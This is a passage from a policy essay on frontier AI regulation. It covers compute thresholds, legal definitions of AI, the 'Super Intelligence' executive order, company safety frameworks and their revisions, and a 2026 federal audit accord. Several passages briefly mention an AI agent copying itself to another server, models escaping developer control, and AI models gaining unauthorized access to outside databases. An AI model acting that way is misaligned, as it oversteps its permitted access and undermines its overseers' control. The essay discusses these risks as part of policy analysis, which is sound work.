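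Its record on the third is mixed. Rijo describes compute as "easy to count and hard to fake", and a regulator with access to a company's records could probably check a total quickly. Outsiders have to guess. Nesov, a well-informed observer, had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and 120 training tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb then gives 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold. After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10^25, below the threshold.

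Revenue tests partly address the complaint that the threshold covers too many models. A start-up whose model crosses 10^26 is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties until it earns more than $500 million a year. Two hundred models could also come from far fewer companies, since the 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 came from 12 developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports this focus on large firms, but argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. A revenue test cannot extend coverage to powerful models below the compute threshold, because it only removes developers from coverage.

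### Proposed replacements

The simplest proposal is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because more of Anthropic's models fall between the two figures.

A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress also used 10^25. The investor David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Others attacked the draft as too weak, including Hashim (2026), who argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House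 bill, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A low threshold brings more models under a law, but the law can still impose very light duties.

Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would have to decide whether to lower the threshold again.

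The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would write the definition and update it regularly. This would address the risk directly and cover dangerous models trained with less compute. But developers could no longer know before training whether the law covered them, and the definition would work only as well as the tests used to measure those capabilities.

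The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a relative definition that counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This keeps the category small without a numerical threshold that has to be updated. But a law using this definition would stop covering a dangerous model once equally capable models had been in wide use for a year. That would be reasonable if the law were about leading companies, but would make little sense if it were about weapons.

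Caputo wants governments to require more transparency and to monitor other inputs too, including data, new algorithms and the computing power that models use to answer questions. McCandlish similarly wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Neither suggestion provides a clear cutoff, so they would work better as grounds for adding a model that a compute test has missed. The Commission's power to designate models serves roughly this purpose in the EU.

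### Who can change the number

Successive California bills kept the 10^26 threshold but gave officials less and less power to revise it. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year, starting by January 2027, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, one of several changes that narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

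The department must assess each year whether the definitions still fit and send its recommendations to the legislature, but it cannot change the definitions itself. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a remedy for "scope creep", the risk that more developers will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The statute's wording supports this reading, because it calls for definitions that cover developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Reviewers who followed that wording closely might raise the threshold even though Anthropic's figures suggest lowering it.

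The review could also reinforce the copying. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the definitions should reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". The most obvious national standards in the United States are New York's and Illinois's laws, which took their threshold from California.

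The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's register listed none in August 2026. In November the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Changing the definition would still require a new statute, and the threshold remained 10^26 in early December.

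The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. It can amend the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, which changes parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Caputo reads the article as a duty to keep the criteria up to date. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more developers cross it.

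The Commission has not used this power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in October 2026. It has had less reason to do so than California, because it can designate a powerful model below the threshold and exempt a weak one above it.

California has no such alternative while it waits for its legislature to act. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect the state's first choices in carrying out SB 53, including which companies it covers, to shape how it manages AI risks for years. New California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so if the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, more than four years after the order that introduced 10^26 as a temporary figure.

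## The legal definition of artificial intelligence

A compute threshold matters only if what a developer trained counts as artificial intelligence. Congress defined the term for US federal law with a sentence from a 2019 international recommendation. The organization that issued the recommendation has since revised that sentence, and the European Union and California use the revised wording. Congress has kept the old wording, even though President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to stop using the words "artificial intelligence".

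### How the OECD's wording reached US law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It adds that such systems have varying levels of autonomy.

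The OECD's expert group had worked out a longer description of AI in 2018, which it wanted to be technically accurate, technology-neutral and useful over both short and long periods, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*.

The US National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, draws on both texts. The first sentence of its definition, now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, repeats the Recommendation's wording except for a comma. The second sentence describes how an AI system perceives its environment, turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to suggest information or action. These steps match the OECD's longer description, a version of which appears in Goos and Savona's *The governance of artificial intelligence*.

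Congress made small changes to that second part. The OECD version allows for "machine and/or human-based" inputs and "real and/or virtual" environments, and accepts models built by hand. The statute changes each "and/or" to "and" and omits models built by hand. Read literally, the sentence covers only systems that take input from both people and machines and perceive both real and virtual environments. That would exclude a factory robot that works from its own sensors. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the sentence as a description of how AI usually works, but the wording suggests that nobody tested it on examples.

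Borrowing a definition had an obvious appeal. The Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* notes that hundreds of definitions exist and welcomes Congress's decision to write one into law. But Congress had already written a different one into a 2018 defence act. That act lists five alternative descriptions of AI, one of which expressly includes "an intelligent software agent", and some later laws on the government's own use of AI rely on that list.

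### Why the OECD changed its definition

OECD countries approved a new version of the definition in November 2023, and the OECD published reasons for each change. "Human-defined objectives" became "explicit or implicit objectives", because developers do not always write a system's objectives into it. The OECD's example was ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's judgments of its answers to guide further training.

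The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. It thought the old list already covered these systems, because it considers content a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. The words "such as" now come before the list, so other outputs can count too.

Under the new wording, a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The definition now refers to "physical" rather than "real" environments, because virtual environments are also real. Its last sentence now mentions that some systems keep adapting after deployment.

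The original Recommendation required a report within five years on how it was working. While preparing that report, member countries decided to update the definition first, partly to influence laws still under negotiation, including the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* described the revision the same way.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had also used the phrase "human-defined objectives", although it already listed "content" among the outputs. Negotiators were still working on the act in late 2023, so they could switch to the new wording before it became law. Congress had passed its definition three years earlier, before the new wording existed. California adopted a shorter version of the new wording in 2024 for several of its legal codes and used it again in SB 53, its frontier AI law.

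| | OECD 2019 | US 2020 act | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same | Same | "Engineered or machine-based" system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Core activity | Makes outputs | Makes outputs; perceives, models and infers | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs |
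| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same | Adds content; list is open | Adds content; list is open | No list |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Varies | Not mentioned | Varies, as does adaptiveness | Varies; may adapt | Varies |

California's version may age best, because it has no list of outputs to fall out of date.

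### Whether the old wording leaves anything out

A chatbot that writes a cover letter plainly qualifies as AI under the newer definitions, since it infers from a request how to generate text. Under the 2020 definition, a company trying to escape a law could argue that a letter is not a prediction, recommendation or decision. But a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, and the OECD itself explains that the old list covers generated content.

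The company could also argue that nobody fully defined the chatbot's objectives, although its developers chose what to train it towards and a user asked for the letter. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 2020 definition and treated generative AI as a class of AI models, so its drafters evidently thought the definition covered generative AI.

An agent that sets its own subgoals is a slightly harder case. For example, a manager might ask an agent to reduce a company's cloud-computing bill, and the agent might decide to collect usage records, rewrite a program and move some files. The manager set the overall objective, and the statute does not require a person to choose each step.

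The statute covers any system that *can* make predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, so the agent would still be AI if it began to pursue a goal nobody gave it, such as copying itself to another server. Its developer might argue that it was no longer working towards human-defined objectives, but it would still be able to do so. Only a machine that could not work towards human goals at all would fall outside the definition. Courts would also be reluctant to exempt the systems people control least from a law about AI.

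A court would therefore be unlikely to exclude either the chatbot or the agent from the definition. The developer's argument would have its best chance in a criminal case, because judges tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the 2020 definition has so far had little to do with punishment, since the part of the U.S. Code (2024) that it governs mostly sets up an advisory committee and research programmes.

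The newer wording may make more difference for simple software. Read alone, the OECD's 2019 sentence arguably covers a thermostat, because it makes decisions that affect a real room to reach a temperature somebody chose. The word "infers" in the newer wording gives a court a reason to exclude the thermostat, and the EU act's preamble goes further and excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A court could reach a similar result under the US definition, because its second sentence refers to models and inference.

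### What depends on the 2020 text

Several later federal texts refer to the 2020 definition or repeat it.

| Text | Use of the 2020 definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | Defines AI for federal research programmes in energy, weather, basic science and veterans' health | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Defined AI for Biden's AI policy, including the 10^26 reporting rule | Revoked |
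| Draft defence bill for 2024 | Repeated the wording | Draft text |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | Defines AI for Trump's policy on American AI dominance | Issued to replace Biden's policy |
| Executive Order 14434 (September 2026) | Defines "Super Intelligence" | In force |

The defence bill appears in *International definitions of ai*, a comparison of national texts, and the January 2025 order is in the Federal Register (2025). The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), names other laws that Congress might have to adapt if it changed the definition, including the CHIPS and Science Act (a 2022 law on semiconductors and research) and the laws that authorize AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

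A president can replace the definition in an executive order by signing a new one. Changing it in statutes is harder, even when they adopt it by cross-reference. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described a traditional presumption that a law citing another by section number adopts the cited text as it stood when the citing law was enacted, without later amendments. Courts can depart from this presumption if Congress clearly intended otherwise. But if Congress amended only section 9401(3), lawyers could argue that older statutes citing it still used the 2020 wording. To be safe, Congress would have to update each of those statutes or add a clause covering them all, so the definition is embedded in Bell's sense, though only modestly.

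### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order as also instructing that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms.

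The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) already covers. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording and apply to the same technologies as before. The order's definition probably includes an ordinary spam filter, although researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

Even renaming artificial intelligence "superintelligence" has met resistance. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appear on government websites. The State Department called one programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would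 not adopt the new term either, except for systems close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey expects the practical burden to come from using two terms at once. A supplier might receive a federal questionnaire about its "SI" while its contracts and state legal duties refer to "AI". The two terms mean the same thing for now, but someone has to check that they still do whenever one of the texts changes.

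The order could still reopen the definition. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence, which could include changes to the legal definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal appeared to be public by early December. Kratsios can only recommend wording, which Congress would have to pass.

### The value of sharing a definition

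Companies gain when governments use the same terms. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *regulatory interoperability* for deliberate overlap and consistency between authorities' rules. This interoperability makes trade easier and helps new companies enter a market, but it also makes it harder for multinationals to seek out the most lenient regulator.

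Their report, which Google's philanthropic arm funded, gives an example of the alternative. By January 2025, about 13 US states had issued executive orders, mostly on the use of AI in state government, without consistent definitions.

Faveri and colleagues also describe the dilemma this creates for rule-makers. A new rule can improve on existing ones but makes the whole system more complicated. Copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches it further. Congress faced this choice in 2020, when copying the OECD was a reasonable way to match other countries. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies had already based their own AI principles on the OECD's text in June 2019. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had also signed up to the Recommendation, according to the OECD (2024).

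The dilemma has since become much easier for the United States to resolve. It belongs to the OECD, which approved the 2023 wording, so its own statute now differs from a standard it supports internationally. Adopting the revision would update the federal definition and bring it closer to European and Californian law. Southern railroads faced a similar choice in the 1880s, when they stood to gain by matching neighbours that had already changed gauge.

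However, they expected to recover the cost of conversion quickly, while few companies would notice a new definition of AI in a law about research programmes. Courts would probably reach the same answer under either wording, so the old definition looks more like Liebowitz and Margolis's harmless accident than a damaging mistake. Congress has had little reason to change it, so its survival is weak evidence of lock-in.

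If Congress used the 2020 text in a law with heavy penalties, companies would have a reason to test its limits in court. It would be easiest to update the text before such a law passes. An entirely new definition of Super Intelligence would be riskier than either OECD version, because it could differ from the definitions in Europe and the states and would be untested in practice. Even identical wording could cover different systems in different places, because judges and regulators interpret it separately. The OECD, for example, counts knowledge-based systems as AI along with machine learning, while European officials must also apply their act's exclusion for software that only follows rules written by people.

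## Company safety frameworks and their passage into law

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had their own by the end of 2025. The law therefore adopted a format that companies had designed, along with some of their choices about which dangers matter. Anthropic has since rewritten much of its policy, which makes frameworks a useful contrast with the compute threshold.

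### How a framework works

A framework starts with *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected this threshold and those of many other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

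The company then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. It may give the model questions written by biologists, or run an *uplift trial* to see how much the model helps novices with a task. Anthropic ran uplift trials on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen.

Each threshold comes with safeguards for any model that reaches it. Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies for dangerous content. They also include tighter security around the model's parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic began applying these safeguards to some models in May 2025.

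A framework also sets out how the company can amend it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, and does not need a regulator's agreement. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes.

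Small details of wording can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines matter because if a company compared each new model only with the previous one, every model might add a little danger without crossing the threshold, even as the total grew.

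### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who helped develop the idea, explains that the first aim is to give a company's staff a strong reason to build protections quickly. They have that reason if the company has declared it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections exist.

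In a post about the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that it also hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape AI laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. The format therefore spread partly by design, unlike the first line of the *Santa Clara* headnote. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of those twenty had not.

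METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many included each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
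| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company kept the right to update its framework, but a third stated no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Companies evidently adopted the framework format more readily than its most costly commitment, which was to stop development under stated conditions.

Governments then adopted this approach. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The company still chooses its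 own thresholds, but it can face a civil penalty if it breaks them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explain why a legislature might leave so much to the companies. They describe an *evidence dilemma* in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. SB 53 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by making companies disclose what they do and find, giving lawmakers evidence for later rules. AEI also thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

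The drawback of this approach is that a small group of specialists decides what a good framework looks like. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves are consistent with Leach's finding that industry witnesses shaped which AI rules US senators saw as feasible, though they don't prove bias.

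### The dangers on the list

METR's summaries of the twelve frameworks show how far companies agree about what to look for.

| Danger | Frameworks that name it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere's |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 | All except Naver's |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
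| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

Companies chose these dangers by working out *threat models*, which are plausible ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for users.

The federal government settled on a similar list early. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave three examples of what would make a model a serious risk: helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Biden signed it six weeks after Anthropic published its first policy, so the order and the policy probably drew on the same discussions. SB 53 covers nearly the same three risks: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that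 a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's code adds harmful manipulation.

The strongest objections came from Europe. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code tells signatories to consider such risks, but it requires all of them to assess only four specific risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

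There are good reasons to keep the list of dangers short. Other laws already deal with discrimination and defamation, whereas nobody can undo a biological attack. A company that has to test for every danger may also not test for any of them well. But companies direct staff and money towards the dangers their frameworks name, so they may find out about a missing one only after people have been hurt.

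The list also shows signs of copying. "CBRN" is a term from military and emergency planning that groups weapons calling for similar protective measures. This grouping is no reason to think AI would help equally with all four. Several companies have narrowed the category. OpenAI and Meta name only biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic's current version also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which METR listed among the threats covered by version 2.2. SB 53 still names all four kinds of weapon and cyberattacks. Keeping the longer list of weapons does little harm, since a developer can deal with nuclear weapons in a paragraph if its models don't add to the danger. For cyberattacks, the older list may well be better, because models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws, as Singer and colleagues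 note.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

A list of dangers needs some idea of how bad the harm must be to count. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Later texts also used deaths and dollars but changed the amounts.

| Text | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
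| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (2025) | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's current policy (2026) | No figure | No figure |

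SB 53 gives no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. Its figures are far lower than the ones companies had chosen, so the law requires developers to plan for many more kinds of accident than the first frameworks did. The exact numbers look like rough guesses, as the 10^26 threshold does, but they probably matter less than that threshold, because no developer can estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened precisely enough to separate 50 deaths from 100.

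The requirement that the harm arise from a "single incident" may exclude more harms. Suppose a model helped criminals steal $10,000 each from 200,000 people in separate frauds. The losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. If a chatbot contributed to separate suicides, as Megan Garcia alleged Character.AI did in one case, those deaths would also fall outside the definition, however many there were. Families can still sue over such deaths, but a company does not have to cover them in its framework.

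Anthropic has declined to adopt the statutory definition in its own policy. In a footnote, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. It addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company now has a voluntary set of commitments, which it can rewrite whenever its board agrees, and another set that has legal force.

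### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels, each with its own safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is safe; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a second one for CBRN weapons |
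| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the main security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon |
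| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; let fewer staff see complete risk reports |

Some of the early rules were guesses that failed when staff tried to apply them. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the figure. Version 1.0 also required new tests every three months, but staff found this left too little time to improve the tests, so version 2.0 extended the interval to six months.

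Another early threshold concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the danger. In 2024 it decided that the abilities it had first described did not require stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing. Anthropic's board could replace this temporary threshold by itself, but only legislatures can now change the 10^26 threshold in state law.

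The changes in version 2.2 are harder to judge. They excluded employees with the skill to steal a model from the list of people Anthropic's main security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would add little to it. That argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect.

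Version 3.0 went much further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures that kept risks acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises only what it expects to achieve by itself. It also publishes stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

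Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

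The other reasons were external. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and some of the strongest protections seemed impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

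The EU's code still requires measurable capability tiers, even though the first company to publish a framework has found its own thresholds hard to measure. The code lets signatories add other measures, such as risk estimates, so it may be flexible enough. SB 53 only requires companies to explain how they define and assess their thresholds, which leaves them more room to change methods.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

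Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. The threshold addresses the concern that AI systems could speed up AI research and produce better systems, which would speed up research again. Under the current version, the threshold is crossed if the company-wide pace of progress doubles and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce a gain of

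9 × 9 = 81

so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling the output of each researcher would not necessarily achieve this, because twice as much research does not always bring twice as much progress.

Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress at its usual pace. If progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, then AI has doubled the pace of progress, but this does not count towards the threshold because the overall trend is steady. Anthropic excluded these cases because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. The drawback is that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

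Anthropic nevertheless announced four months later that it had met the threshold. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for a planned share sale, had warned investors that the company might do so imminently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the next filing, of 10 November, in which Anthropic wrote that it had based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before that filing, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that it had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

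The finding counts against the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July to avoid ever meeting it. The policy lets the company act on what it expects as well as what it has observed, and Anthropic used that provision sooner than it had to.

What the finding requires is less clear. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards in place for a model that crossed a threshold. Version 3.4 lists work that Anthropic will do, such as logging all its important development activity and using AI to search the logs for threats. It also recommends that any developer that reaches this point make a strong case that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to stop if it can't make one.

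The duty to obtain an outside review is also uncertain. It applies when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. But the November finding was about the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 does not qualify. On a strict reading, a company could meet the threshold without having a model that triggers a review. Anthropic may well commission a review anyway, and its trust can demand one. Anthropic said version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, so it had not yet amended the text to settle the point.

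### Learning or weakening

Supporters of easy amendment can point to the sixfold buffer. Nobody knew how to measure it, and keeping it would have forced staff to pretend they could. Anthropic also makes its revisions easy to check by publishing old versions beside new ones, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the last report. GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep.

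The opposing view is that the promise to hold back a model was meant to give staff a reason to finish the safeguards, and it does so only if they believe the company will keep it. If they expect the board to rewrite the promise when it becomes expensive, they lose that reason. Another concern, raised by GovAI, is that other companies could use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to make up for it.

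Each description fits some of the changes. A revision looks like learning when it responds to new evidence about the danger or the tests, as the removal of the buffer did, and like weakening when the danger is the same but the promise has become harder to keep. Version 3.0 has elements of both, because it responded to ambiguous test results, which were new evidence, but also to slow governments and competitors who might not stop, neither of which makes a model safer. The rewrite was therefore a retreat from the promise to keep risks acceptable whatever others did, even if that promise had become unrealistic.

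In return, Anthropic added some checks that make a bad decision harder to hide, though most of them do not prevent one. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and, about once a year, commission an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case for safety.

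SB 53 similarly lets a developer change the safety framework that the law requires, but the developer must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law therefore mainly prevents a company from dropping its first choices without explaining why in public, and does little to make the company keep them.

### Auditors and federal model review

The federal government is now encouraging new norms of its own. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

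The accord had no deadlines at first. Administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
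| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended and to stop them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. AI models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

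The companies had four weeks from the meeting to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Someone also has to decide what they may see, whom they report to and what counts as a failure. Under its own policy, Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and tries to avoid those whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews and calls its own approach an experiment.

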